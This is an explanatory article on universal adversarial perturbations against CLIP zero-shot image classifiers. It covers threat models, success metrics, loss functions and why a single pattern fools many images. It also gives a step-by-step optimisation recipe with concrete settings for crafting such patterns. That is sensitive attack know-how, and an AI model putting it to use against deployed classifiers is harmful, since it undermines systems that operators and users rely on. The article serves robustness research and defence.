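# Universal adversarial perturbations against CLIP zero-shot image classifiers

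## What is a universal perturbation, and what does it attack in CLIP?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. An attacker computes the pattern once and can then add it, unchanged, to any image. Researchers first described such patterns in 2016, for classifiers with a fixed set of categories. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021, labels an image by comparing it with short texts that name the categories, and whoever runs the model can change those texts at any time. An attacker may therefore not know, when computing the pattern, which categories the model will be given.

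### CLIP as a zero-shot classifier

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder, $f_I$, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The text encoder, $f_T$, turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length, so pictures and sentences occupy one shared space and anyone can measure how well a given picture fits a given sentence. The measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

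Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths do not affect it.

The two encoders produce similar embeddings for an image and its matching text because they were trained together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet, without adding category labels. At each training step, they computed the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones.

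OpenAI trained eight versions of CLIP. Five use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as the image encoder, and three use a Vision Transformer, which divides the picture into square tiles. Names such as ViT-B/16 give the size of the transformer (B for base, L for large) and the width of a tile in pixels. Other groups have since trained similar encoders on other data, so "CLIP" now refers to a family of models, and a perturbation that works on one may not work on another.

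To classify with CLIP, the user writes down a class list, the names of the categories to choose from, and puts each name into a prompt template such as "a photo of a {class}". This gives one text $t_k$ for each class $k$. The predicted label is the class whose text lies closest to the image:

$$\hat{k}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(f_I(x),\,f_T(t_k)\big)$$

This is the zero-shot rule, "zero-shot" because the classifier has had no training on those particular classes.

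A user might give CLIP a photograph of a beagle and the class list *cat, dog, truck*, and get similarities of 0.22, 0.27 and 0.16 (invented figures). The label is then "dog". CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, before converting them to probabilities. At a factor of 100, the 0.05 gap between "dog" and "cat" gives "dog" a probability above 99%. Changing the list to *beagle, poodle, husky* creates a different classifier without changing any weights in either network. The text encoder produces three new embeddings, while the photograph's embedding stays the same. The similarities might now be 0.29, 0.24 and 0.23, which makes the label "beagle".

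CLIP works well enough as a zero-shot classifier for people to use it. The best of the original models reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on those images. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP did poorly on specialised material such as satellite pictures and German traffic signs. The wording of the text prompts also affects accuracy. A class name on its own can be ambiguous ("crane" can mean the machine or the bird, and ImageNet has both), and using the template "a photo of a" added 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy. Averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

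Radford and colleagues point out that this rule amounts to an ordinary linear classifier, with features from the image encoder and weights from the text encoder. The boundary between any two classes $j$ and $k$ is flat and consists of the image embeddings equally similar to $t_j$ and $t_k$. An attacker who can alter only the image cannot move these boundaries, so the perturbation has to move the embedding $f_I(x)$. If it moves the beagle's embedding so that the similarities to *cat, dog, truck* become 0.23, 0.21 and 0.18, the label changes to "cat". If the user then changes the list to *beagle, poodle, husky*, the same embedding may or may not be misclassified, because the boundaries are different.

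### One picture or all of them

Most adversarial attacks work on one picture at a time. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the per-image attack on the zero-shot classifier as a search. Given an image $x$ with true label $y$, find an image $z$ such that

$$\arg\max_k\ \cos\big(f_I(z),f_T(t_k)\big)\neq y,\qquad \|z-x\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, limits how far $z$ may stray from $x$. In practice the attacker follows the gradient of the classification loss, the direction in pixel space that most quickly makes the correct label less likely. Schlarmann and colleagues describe the original CLIP as completely non-robust to attacks of this kind, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), a recent paper on defences, still starts from that vulnerability.

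Each per-image perturbation belongs to its picture. A new picture needs a new search, and the search needs a model whose gradients the attacker can compute. A universal perturbation $\delta$ has to satisfy a harder condition, because the attacker fixes it before seeing the pictures:

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\hat{k}(x+\delta)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\rho,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is an image drawn at random from some large population, and $\rho$ is the share of images on which the attacker will accept failure. "Universal" means *most images from that population*. The definition doesn't guarantee that the pattern will work on other populations, class lists or encoders, so that has to be tested. Once the pattern has been computed, attacking a new image only requires adding the pattern to it.

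The existence of such patterns was a surprise. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed them for six ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 training images for each pattern, and tested them on 50,000 other images. Each pattern changed pixel values by at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, yet a single pattern changed the predicted label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of the test images, depending on the network. For one network, GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, still changed over 30% of the labels. The patterns also transferred between networks to some extent. One made for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of the other five networks.

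Those six networks all classified images into the same 1,000 categories, and the attacker's algorithm pushed images across the fixed boundaries between those categories. With CLIP, the attacker can target the embedding directly without relying on any boundary, for instance by making the altered image's embedding as different as possible from the original's.

### Budgets and norms

Researchers limit how much the pattern can change an image, because without a limit it could fool the classifier trivially by covering the whole picture. The limit depends on how they measure the size of the change.

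The usual choice is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

A colour image stores three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. A budget of $\varepsilon=12/255$ lets every one of them move up or down by at most 12 steps, a little under 5% of the range. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the change instead:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

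L2 and L∞ limits permit different patterns. In their L2 experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed a perturbation norm of 2,000, compared with roughly 50,000 for an average image, and changed between 82.0% and 90.3% of labels. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, and an L2 norm of 2,000 is enough to change every value by about 5 steps. The same norm also allows a perturbation that changes about 60 values across the whole range from black to full brightness and leaves the rest alone, which an L∞ limit of 12 would forbid.

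Results labelled L2 are not always comparable, because some researchers set no hard limit on the perturbation's size. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) add a penalty proportional to $\|\delta\|_2$ to the loss, so their L2 perturbations tend to be small but have no guaranteed maximum size.

Universal patterns are generally allowed larger pixel changes than per-image ones. Schlarmann and colleagues test per-image attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, chose 12/255 for a universal pattern, and Huang and colleagues followed them. Fang and colleagues had tried several budgets on image-text retrieval, the task of finding the text that matches an image or the reverse. Their attack lost most of its effectiveness at 4/255 and improved little between 12/255 and 16/255. They attribute the weak result at 4/255 to the budget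 being too small for a pattern that has to work on many different images. This is plausible, but they tested only one method of making patterns, and a better one might need a smaller budget. A success rate at 12/255 should not be compared directly with a per-image result at 2/255, because the larger budget gives the attacker more freedom.

The budget is a rough proxy for what people notice. For example, a faint texture at 12/255 may be invisible over foliage but visible against a clear sky. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their patterns quasi-imperceptible and offer example images as evidence.

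A patch gives up on subtlety. It replaces a small region of the picture outright and leaves the rest untouched:

$$x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

The mask $m$ marks the region, $\Delta$ holds the new pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. Here, the region's area needs to be limited. The symbol $\varepsilon$ can mislead because Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCLIP*, set it to 0.03 for their patch but describe it as the "noise percentage of each sample", not a 3% limit on the change in each pixel value.

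### What the attacker holds

The attacker computes the pattern on a surrogate encoder, then uses it against the victim encoder, the one inside the system under attack. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights, so the surrogate and victim can be the same network. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither. The attacker can either send the victim many queries and learn from its answers, or use a transfer attack, which computes the pattern on available encoders and relies on it to work on the victim. Huang and colleagues use transfer attacks and count any test as white-box if the victim is among the surrogates.

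CLIP's weights are public, so an intermediate case is common. A company builds a product on a CLIP encoder, and an attacker can download the same encoder but does not know what the company has built. Zhou and colleagues call this attacker "quasi-black-box". Their attacker has the encoder but not its training data, and does not know the task the encoder is now used for. The company may have trained a small classifier on the encoder's output. The victim systems in Zhou and colleagues' classification experiments work this way.

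Huang and colleagues call the same setting white-box, because the attacker has the weights of the encoder that embeds the victim's images. Their label seems better for a zero-shot classifier, which has no extra trained layer to hide. Apart from the encoder, the classifier consists of a class list and a prompt template. A quasi-black-box attacker lacks only this text, and an attack on the image embedding doesn't need it. Black-box results, where the attacker doesn't know the encoder, should therefore be considered separately from quasi-black-box results.

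Some attacks also assume the attacker can change the text. Fang and colleagues produce both a pixel pattern and a word that replaces one word of the sentence, and their main retrieval results use both. In zero-shot classification, the operator writes the class names, so an attacker who can only submit pictures can use only the pixel pattern.

### Measures of success

Suppose a zero-shot classifier labels 700 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 280 once every image carries the pattern. Accuracy has fallen from 70% to 28%. The *accuracy drop* is the plain difference, 42 percentage points. The *relative accuracy loss* divides that difference by the accuracy there was to lose:

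$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{attacked accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}=\frac{70-28}{70}=60\%$$

Both figures are correct. Researchers use "attack success rate" for both of them and for a third quantity, so anyone comparing papers has to check the definition in each one.

| Quantity | Name in the source | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy | "attack success rate" in Zhou and colleagues | 42 points |
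| The same difference divided by clean accuracy | "non-targeted attack success rate" in Huang and colleagues | 60% |
| Share of originally correct cases that fail | "attack success rate" in Fang and colleagues, for retrieval | 60% or more |
| Share of all images with a wrong label | "fooling rate" in Zhou and colleagues | 72% |
| Share of all images whose label changes | "fooling ratio" in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 42% or more |

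Two entries have no exact value because the accuracies alone do not determine them. A pattern occasionally turns a wrong label into the right one. If it did so for 20 images, it must have made 440 correct labels wrong to bring the number of correct labels down to 280, and the share of originally correct cases that fail would be 63%. The share of changed labels also counts images that go from one wrong label to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. The survey *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses "fooling rate" in its usual sense, to mean this share of changed labels, which can be measured without knowing the true labels.

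The share of wrong labels has a different weakness. In the example, it was 30% before any attack, so a pattern with no effect would still score 30%.

The same attack on the same dataset can score about 65%, 86% or 90%, depending on the metric. In one test, Zhou and colleagues put a patch on images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and attacked a classifier built on CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. They report an "attack success rate" of 65.01%, which is the drop in accuracy, and a fooling rate of 89.73%, which is the share of attacked images given a wrong label. Accuracy therefore fell from 75.28% to 10.27%, a relative loss of 86%.

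Relative accuracy loss is useful for comparing datasets because CLIP's clean accuracy varies so much between them. A 30-point drop removes about a third of the accuracy when it starts at 95%, but most of it when it starts at 35%. However, the measure understates the damage when there are few classes. If a perturbation makes CLIP assign the same label to every image in a balanced ten-class test, CLIP still gets a tenth of them right, so a fall from 90% accuracy is a relative loss of only 89%. With 1,000 classes, the same failure would give a relative loss very close to 100%.

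All these measures count any error. A *targeted universal perturbation* aims to make every image match one text chosen by the attacker, and its success rate is the share of images that do. For ordinary classifiers, Weng and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, since the attack isn't needed to get them labelled that way. With CLIP, the target can be a text that isn't one of the classes. Huang and colleagues put the attacker's text into the prompt template, add it to the class list, and count a success when the image's embedding is closer to that text than to any real class.

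The attacker's text is included as an extra option only to measure the attack, and the operator of a real classifier would have no reason to list it. Without that option, the classifier would assign the listed class closest to the perturbed image's embedding. A targeted success rate of 80% therefore means that the perturbation moved four in five images closer to the attacker's text than to any class name. The labels the operator would see depend on which classes are listed.

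## How is one perturbation optimised against image-text similarity?

To make a universal perturbation, an attacker starts with random noise and improves it in small steps, each chosen to do the most harm on average across a batch of images. Some measures of harm require captions or the target classifier's class list, but one requires no text, even though CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text.

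### The loop

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original algorithm took one image at a time. If the current pattern failed to change an image's label, the algorithm searched for the smallest extra change that would, and added it to the pattern. This was slow, because every image needed its own search. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced it with a single optimisation problem:

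$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i+\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which rises as the model does worse on an image. The attacker looks for the single $\delta$ that maximises the average loss over $N$ images. Shafahi and colleagues' method produced perturbations 13 times faster than the original method.

Huang and colleagues use the same approach against CLIP. With one surrogate encoder, the procedure is:

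1. Fill $\delta$, an array the size of an image, with random noise.
2. Draw a batch of images from the surrogate dataset and add the same $\delta$ to each one.
3. Pass the images through the surrogate encoder, compute the loss for each, and average over the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to $\delta$. For each pixel value, this gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when the value rises slightly.
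5. Move every value of $\delta$ by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that helps the attack.
6. Clip any value that has passed $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ back to the limit.
7. Keep $\delta$ and return to step 2 with a new batch.

Steps 4 to 6 fit on one line:

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta-\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\Big)\Big)$$

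$B$ is the batch, and the sign function turns each number into +1, −1 or 0. The minus sign before $\eta$ is for a loss that the attacker wants to lower, such as a similarity, and becomes a plus for one the attacker wants to raise. The encoder's weights don't change.

Taking the sign of the gradient discards its size, so every value moves by the same amount. Shafahi and colleagues compared this with other update rules on a CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 95.2% on clean images. Plain gradient steps reduced its accuracy to 42.56%, and sign steps reduced it to 13.79%. Momentum and Adam did about as well as sign steps, so using the sign is convenient but not essential.

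A per-image attack uses nearly the same steps but without the average over images. In the usual form, given in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025), the attacker maximises the loss for a single image. For the same loss and budget, the best universal perturbation can never beat the best per-image perturbations, because a per-image attacker is free to choose the same pattern every time:

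$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(x_i+\delta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\ \max_{\delta_i}\ \ell(x_i+\delta_i)$$

This helps explain why researchers usually give universal perturbations a larger budget.

### One update by hand

Suppose a batch contains two images, A and B, and the attacker wants to lower the similarity between each perturbed image and its clean original. The table shows the updates to four of the 150,528 values in $\delta$, on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 12 and a step of 0.5. The gradients are invented and are given in thousandths of similarity per unit of pixel value.

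| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current $\delta$ | 3.0 | −5.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Gradient for image A | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Gradient for image B | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average gradient | −0.4 | +0.15 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Step | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| New $\delta$ after clipping | 3.5 | −5.5 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

Raising $\delta$ at values 1 and 3 lowers the similarity for both images, although value 3 reaches the limit after moving only 0.2. At value 2, the two gradients have opposite signs. Image A's gradient is larger, so the value moves in the direction that lowers A's similarity. At value 4, the two gradients cancel, so the value doesn't change.

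Multiplying each gradient by the change made gives the approximate effect of the update. A's similarity falls by 0.56 thousandths and B's by 0.15 thousandths, so both images end up further from their originals, even though the change to value 2 by itself raised B's similarity.

An update computed for A alone would also have lowered value 4. A's similarity would then have fallen by 0.81, but B's would have risen by 0.10. Averaging lowers A's similarity by less, but produces a pattern that also lowers B's. In a batch of a thousand images, a change that lowers similarity for most of them contributes more to the average than one that does so for only a few.

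Averaging gradients before taking their signs can give a different update from taking the signs first. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one pixel value has a gradient of 0.70 at one step and −0.01 at the next. The average is clearly positive, but the signs are +1 and −1, so the two steps cancel. Similarly, value 2 in the table would go down by 0.5 and then back up if the attacker processed A and B in separate steps.

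Larger batches reduce this problem because their average gradients vary less from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers, but not CLIP, and found that increasing the batch size improved the patterns up to a point and then made them worse. They think very large batches make the patterns fit the training images and the surrogate model too closely, so they add up the gradients from many small batches before taking the sign. Patterns made and tested on the same classifier changed 95.93% of labels on average, a small gain over the 94.88% for the best earlier method.

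### Four losses

The loop works with any loss that has a gradient. Four kinds are relevant to CLIP, and each requires different information.

| Loss | What the attacker tries to do | Needed besides images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-embedding | Move the image's embedding away from its clean embedding | Nothing |
| Matching-text | Move it away from the text that describes the image | A caption for each image |
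| Classification | Make the correct class less likely | The class list, a prompt template and usually labels |
| Chosen-text | Move it towards one text | That text |

The clean-embedding loss is the one Huang and colleagues use for untargeted attacks. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),\,f_I(x)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over images. The image encoder provides both embeddings, so the attacker can use any collection of photographs and doesn't need the text encoder. The random start in step 1 is useful here. When $\delta$ is zero, the two embeddings are identical and their similarity is at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in.

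This loss doesn't use a class list, so the attacker can try the finished perturbation on any list without recomputing it. However, the loss doesn't measure misclassification. The beagle photograph has similarities of 0.22, 0.27 and 0.16 to *cat*, *dog* and *truck*. If the perturbation lowers all three by 0.10, the embedding has moved, but *dog* still has the highest similarity, so the label doesn't change.

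Results on older classifiers suggest this is less of a handicap than it seems. Weng and colleagues compared six losses for untargeted attacks, including a similar one that lowers the cosine similarity between a network's class scores before and after the attack. They optimised patterns directly on a ResNet-50 and tested them on four other networks. The cosine loss changed 71.3% of labels on average, compared with 61.5% for the next best loss.

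The matching-text loss uses a caption $t$ for each image, and the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\,\cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),\,f_T(t)\big)$$

Captions describe a picture's contents without reference to a class list, so this loss doesn't tie the pattern to particular classes either. But it requires the text encoder and a set of captioned images. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) used 1,000 images with their matching texts, and the attack in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) still learns from image-text pairs.

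Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, compared a loss based only on the clean embedding with one that also pushes the image away from its caption. They computed both perturbations on Flickr30K images, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, and tested them on how well other encoders retrieved the right captions for images from MSCOCO. Both datasets consist of captioned photographs. Adding captions to the loss raised the attack's success rate from 58.9% to 66.7% against CLIP's ResNet-50 and from 35.2% to 43.4% against ViT-L/14, but only from 40.8% to 41.3% against ViT-B/32. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the rate by less than a point against three of the other four CLIP encoders and lowered it by 1.6 points against the fourth. Any benefit could well be smaller in zero-shot classification, which doesn't require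 matching images with captions.

Fang and colleagues adapted two older universal attacks to push images away from their captions, but the results were poor, especially in black-box tests. They therefore designed a more complicated loss and trained a separate network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation.

The classification loss is the one that per-image attackers normally use against CLIP. For an image of class $y$, the attacker maximises the cross-entropy:

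$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x+\delta),f_T(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x+\delta),f_T(t_k))/\tau\big)}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the correct class. The temperature $\tau$ is the inverse of CLIP's learned scaling factor and is typically 0.01, according to *ATAC* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) uses the same kind of cross-entropy to train a more robust image encoder. An attacker without labels can treat the encoder's prediction for the clean image as the correct class, as Liu and colleagues do with ordinary classifiers, but working without the class list is harder.

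The gradient shows how closely this loss depends on the list. Let $u$ be the image embedding and $w_k$ the text embedding of class $k$, all scaled to length 1, and let $p_k$ be the probability of class $k$. Then, for one image:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}}{\partial u}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k p_k\,(w_k-w_y)$$

The attack pushes the image embedding away from the correct class text and towards the others, most strongly towards those to which CLIP already assigns a high probability. It doesn't push in directions along which the class texts don't differ. Ten class texts can differ from one another in at most nine independent directions, while an embedding in CLIP's ViT-B models has 512 dimensions. If the operator replaces *cat, dog, truck* with *beagle, poodle, husky*, the new texts may differ mainly in directions in which the attack didn't push. An attacker who knows the operator's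 class list can use a loss that measures misclassification directly, but without the list the attacker could guess the classes or use a long general list, such as the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

Cross-entropy also causes a problem when averaged over images. In an ordinary classifier it has no upper limit, so a perturbation could reach a high average by making the model extremely wrong about a few images without affecting the rest. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss for each image. CLIP's similarities lie between −1 and 1, which limits the loss, but at a temperature of 0.01 that limit is above 200, while a loss of about 0.7 is enough to tip a choice between two classes. Losses based directly on cosine similarity don't need a cap, because each image contributes between −1 and 1.

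The chosen-text loss produces a targeted universal perturbation. The attacker picks a text $t_{\text{adv}}$ and maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),\,f_T(t_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

The target text can be anything, and one that Huang and colleagues used was a sentence about Godzilla swimming in a harbour. The attacker needs the text encoder but no captions, labels or class list. They can reuse the perturbation against different class lists, but a new target requires a new optimisation.

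*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a variant that maximises the probability of one chosen concept. During optimisation, the attacker rotates, scales, shifts and flips the images at random and blanks out parts of them, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on small local details.

### The simplest published version

Huang and colleagues' main attack draws on many surrogate encoders. For comparison, they also ran the clean-embedding loss with just one, and they call this version "vanilla". They list these settings for their experiments:

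| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Surrogate dataset | ImageNet |
| Image size | 224 by 224 pixels |
| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 12/255 |
| Step $\eta$ | 0.5/255 |
| Batch size | 1,024 images |
| Length | One epoch (one pass through the dataset) |

One pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 1,250 steps at this batch size. Moving a value in $\delta$ from zero to the limit takes at least 24 steps, so each value can reach the limit and change direction many times in one pass.

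The choice of training images seems to matter little. When Huang and colleagues repeated a 16-encoder version of their attack with MSCOCO instead of ImageNet, the mean relative accuracy loss fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%. Weng and colleagues found similar results for the two datasets on ordinary classifiers. They also achieved a high fooling rate on ResNet-50 with only 100 training images, though they made and tested those perturbations on the same network.

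Huang and colleagues tested the single-encoder pattern on eight datasets and nine victim encoders, none of them a surrogate. The mean relative accuracy loss was 48.4%. The results for each dataset, averaged over the nine victims, vary widely:

| Dataset | Content | Relative accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures, 100 categories | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 categories | 72.7% |
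| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 72.3% |
| Food101 | Dishes | 49.9% |
| ImageNet | General photographs, 1,000 categories | 31.2% |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 27.6% |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 26.3% |
| STL-10 | General photographs, 10 categories | 19.2% |

The attacker optimised the pattern on ImageNet images, but it did more damage on four other datasets than on ImageNet. These are all black-box results, so they depend on how well the pattern transfers to other encoders as well as on how well the optimisation worked. They probably also depend on the surrogate encoder, which Huang and colleagues don't name. To their surprise, such a simple loss did about as well in their tests as attacks designed specifically for CLIP.

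## Why can one perturbation mislead CLIP on most images?

One perturbation can make CLIP mislabel most photographs, even when they show things as different as beagles, trucks and cheesecakes. The simplest explanation is that the perturbation moves every image's embedding in roughly the same direction. This explains some of the published results well and others only in part.

### A common shift

Let $z=f_I(x)$ be the embedding of a clean image. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that adding the pattern gives

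$$f_I(x+\delta)\approx z+v$$

with the same $v$ for every image. Let $w_k$ again be the embedding of class $k$'s text, scaled to length 1. The similarity to class $k$ is now $(z+v)\cdot w_k$ divided by the length of $z+v$. That length is the same for every class, so dividing by it doesn't affect which class wins. Class $k$ therefore beats the true class $y$ when

$$v\cdot(w_k-w_y)\;>\;z\cdot(w_y-w_k)$$

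The right-hand side is the clean image's margin, the correct class's lead over class $k$. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the image. A common shift therefore adds a fixed amount, $v\cdot w_k$, to each class's score, and an image changes label when the amount added to class $k$ exceeds the amount added to the correct class by more than the margin.

Suppose the bonuses are −0.04 for *cat*, −0.05 for *dog* and +0.08 for *truck*. The table shows their effect on three photographs. Its figures are also invented, and it omits the final division by length.

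| Photograph | Clean scores (cat, dog, truck) | Scores after the shift | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.22, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.22, 0.24 | Changes to truck |
| Cat | 0.28, 0.22, 0.15 | 0.24, 0.17, 0.23 | Stays cat |
| Truck | 0.15, 0.14, 0.27 | 0.11, 0.09, 0.35 | Stays truck |

For the beagle, *dog* led *truck* by 0.11, but the bonuses raise *truck* by 0.13 more than *dog*, so the label changes to "truck". The cat photograph keeps its label because *cat* led *truck* by 0.13 and the bonuses raise *truck* by only 0.12 more than *cat*. A shift one and a half times as long would change that label to "truck" too.

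No shift in this direction can make the classifier mislabel the truck photograph, because *truck* has the largest bonus and its lead can only grow. As the shift gets longer, the classifier assigns all the other images to the favoured class, while that class's own images stay correct. With $K$ classes of equal size, accuracy settles at $1/K$, though it can dip slightly lower on the way if the clean classifier already mislabels some images of the favoured class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that, with two classes, a fixed vector can fool a linear classifier on only half of a balanced dataset.

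The strongest published attacks seem to reach this floor. A patch that Huang and colleagues made from 64 surrogate encoders caused a relative accuracy loss of 99.9% on ImageNet but only 89.7% on STL-10, which has ten classes. A fall from 97% accuracy to 10% would give that 89.7% loss. However, an accuracy of $1/K$ shows only that the classifier gives almost every image the same label. An attack that erased the image's content and sent every embedding to the same point would produce the same accuracy without any common shift.

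### Predictions under one real perturbation

Huang and colleagues also list the labels OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder gives most often when every image carries one of their perturbations. The last column shows the share each class would get if the labels were spread evenly.

| Dataset | Most frequent labels | Even share |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ray, 99.2% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ship, 87.6%; airplane, 8.6% | 10% |
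| GTSRB | Ice warning sign, 76.0%; stop sign, 4.3% | 2.3% |
| SUN397 | Cheese factory, 30.7%; trench, 10.7% | 0.25% |
| ImageNet | Jay, 18.0%; dust jacket, 3.4%; kuvasz, 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Food101 | Cheese plate, 16.7%; grilled cheese sandwich, 14.6%; cheesecake, 12.4% | 1% |
| Stanford Cars | Bentley Arnage, 9.8%; Honda Odyssey, 8.0% | 0.5% |

The first three rows are roughly what we would expect from a long common shift. On CIFAR-100, the encoder labels 99.2% of images as rays (the fish). Its accuracy can't exceed 1.8%, because only 1% of the images are rays and it labels only 0.8% as anything else.

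The winning classes have no shared meaning, and Huang and colleagues conclude that these perturbations don't consistently steer the encoder towards one class. This is compatible with a common shift, because the vector $v$ need not correspond to any concept. The winner is the text on the current class list with the largest $v\cdot w_k$, so the same shift can produce unrelated winners on different lists.

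On ImageNet, CLIP assigns less than a fifth of the images to the top class, so the shift isn't long enough to determine the label alone. With a shorter shift, the photograph still has some influence, and CLIP chooses a class that has both a large bonus and a fair resemblance to the image. Food101 fits this explanation, since three cheese dishes together receive 43.7% of the labels. This might happen if the shift favoured all cheese-related texts and the photograph determined which one CLIP chose.

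The ImageNet results are harder to explain in this way because the most frequent labels have little in common. They include jay (a bird), dust jacket (a book's paper cover) and kuvasz (a large white dog). The texts for these labels may all happen to have large bonuses, or the shift may differ from image to image. The list of labels isn't enough to tell which, but anyone with the encoder could estimate each class's bonus from half of the images, then check whether those fixed bonuses predict the labels of the other half.

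The number of classes only partly explains the perturbation's effect. The single-encoder perturbation did far more damage on CIFAR-10 than on STL-10, although both have ten classes. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and CLIP's margins on such blurry images are probably smaller.

Ordinary classifiers can behave more like the simple model, even on ImageNet. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that an undefended ImageNet classifier gave nearly every image the same wrong label under an untargeted universal perturbation. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows pointed to a single "dominant" label, although the original algorithm had no target labels. The team guesses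 that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from many starting points.

### Boundaries that line up

The oldest explanation concerns the decision boundaries around different images. For each image, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed its label. This perturbation is perpendicular to the nearest boundary, so it shows which way that boundary faces. If the boundaries around different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as large as the random noise needed to change a label.

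A universal perturbation can be much smaller than random noise that changes as many labels. On CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, a random pattern with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same size changed 85%. The smallest perturbations that change the labels of different images lie mostly within a small set of directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions, out of roughly 150,000, changed 38% of the labels on new images. Similar decision boundaries around different images therefore explain part of the effect, and the rest comes from the attacker's algorithm choosing a good direction within this set.

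*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) also found that most per-image perturbations lie within a small set of directions, but that models trained to resist attacks lack such shared directions. The damage to undefended models varied by class. On VGG-16, the method changed 46% of labels on average, but under 20% for 77 ImageNet classes and over 80% for 37 others. Fixed bonuses would produce some variation, since classes differ in their bonuses and typical margins.

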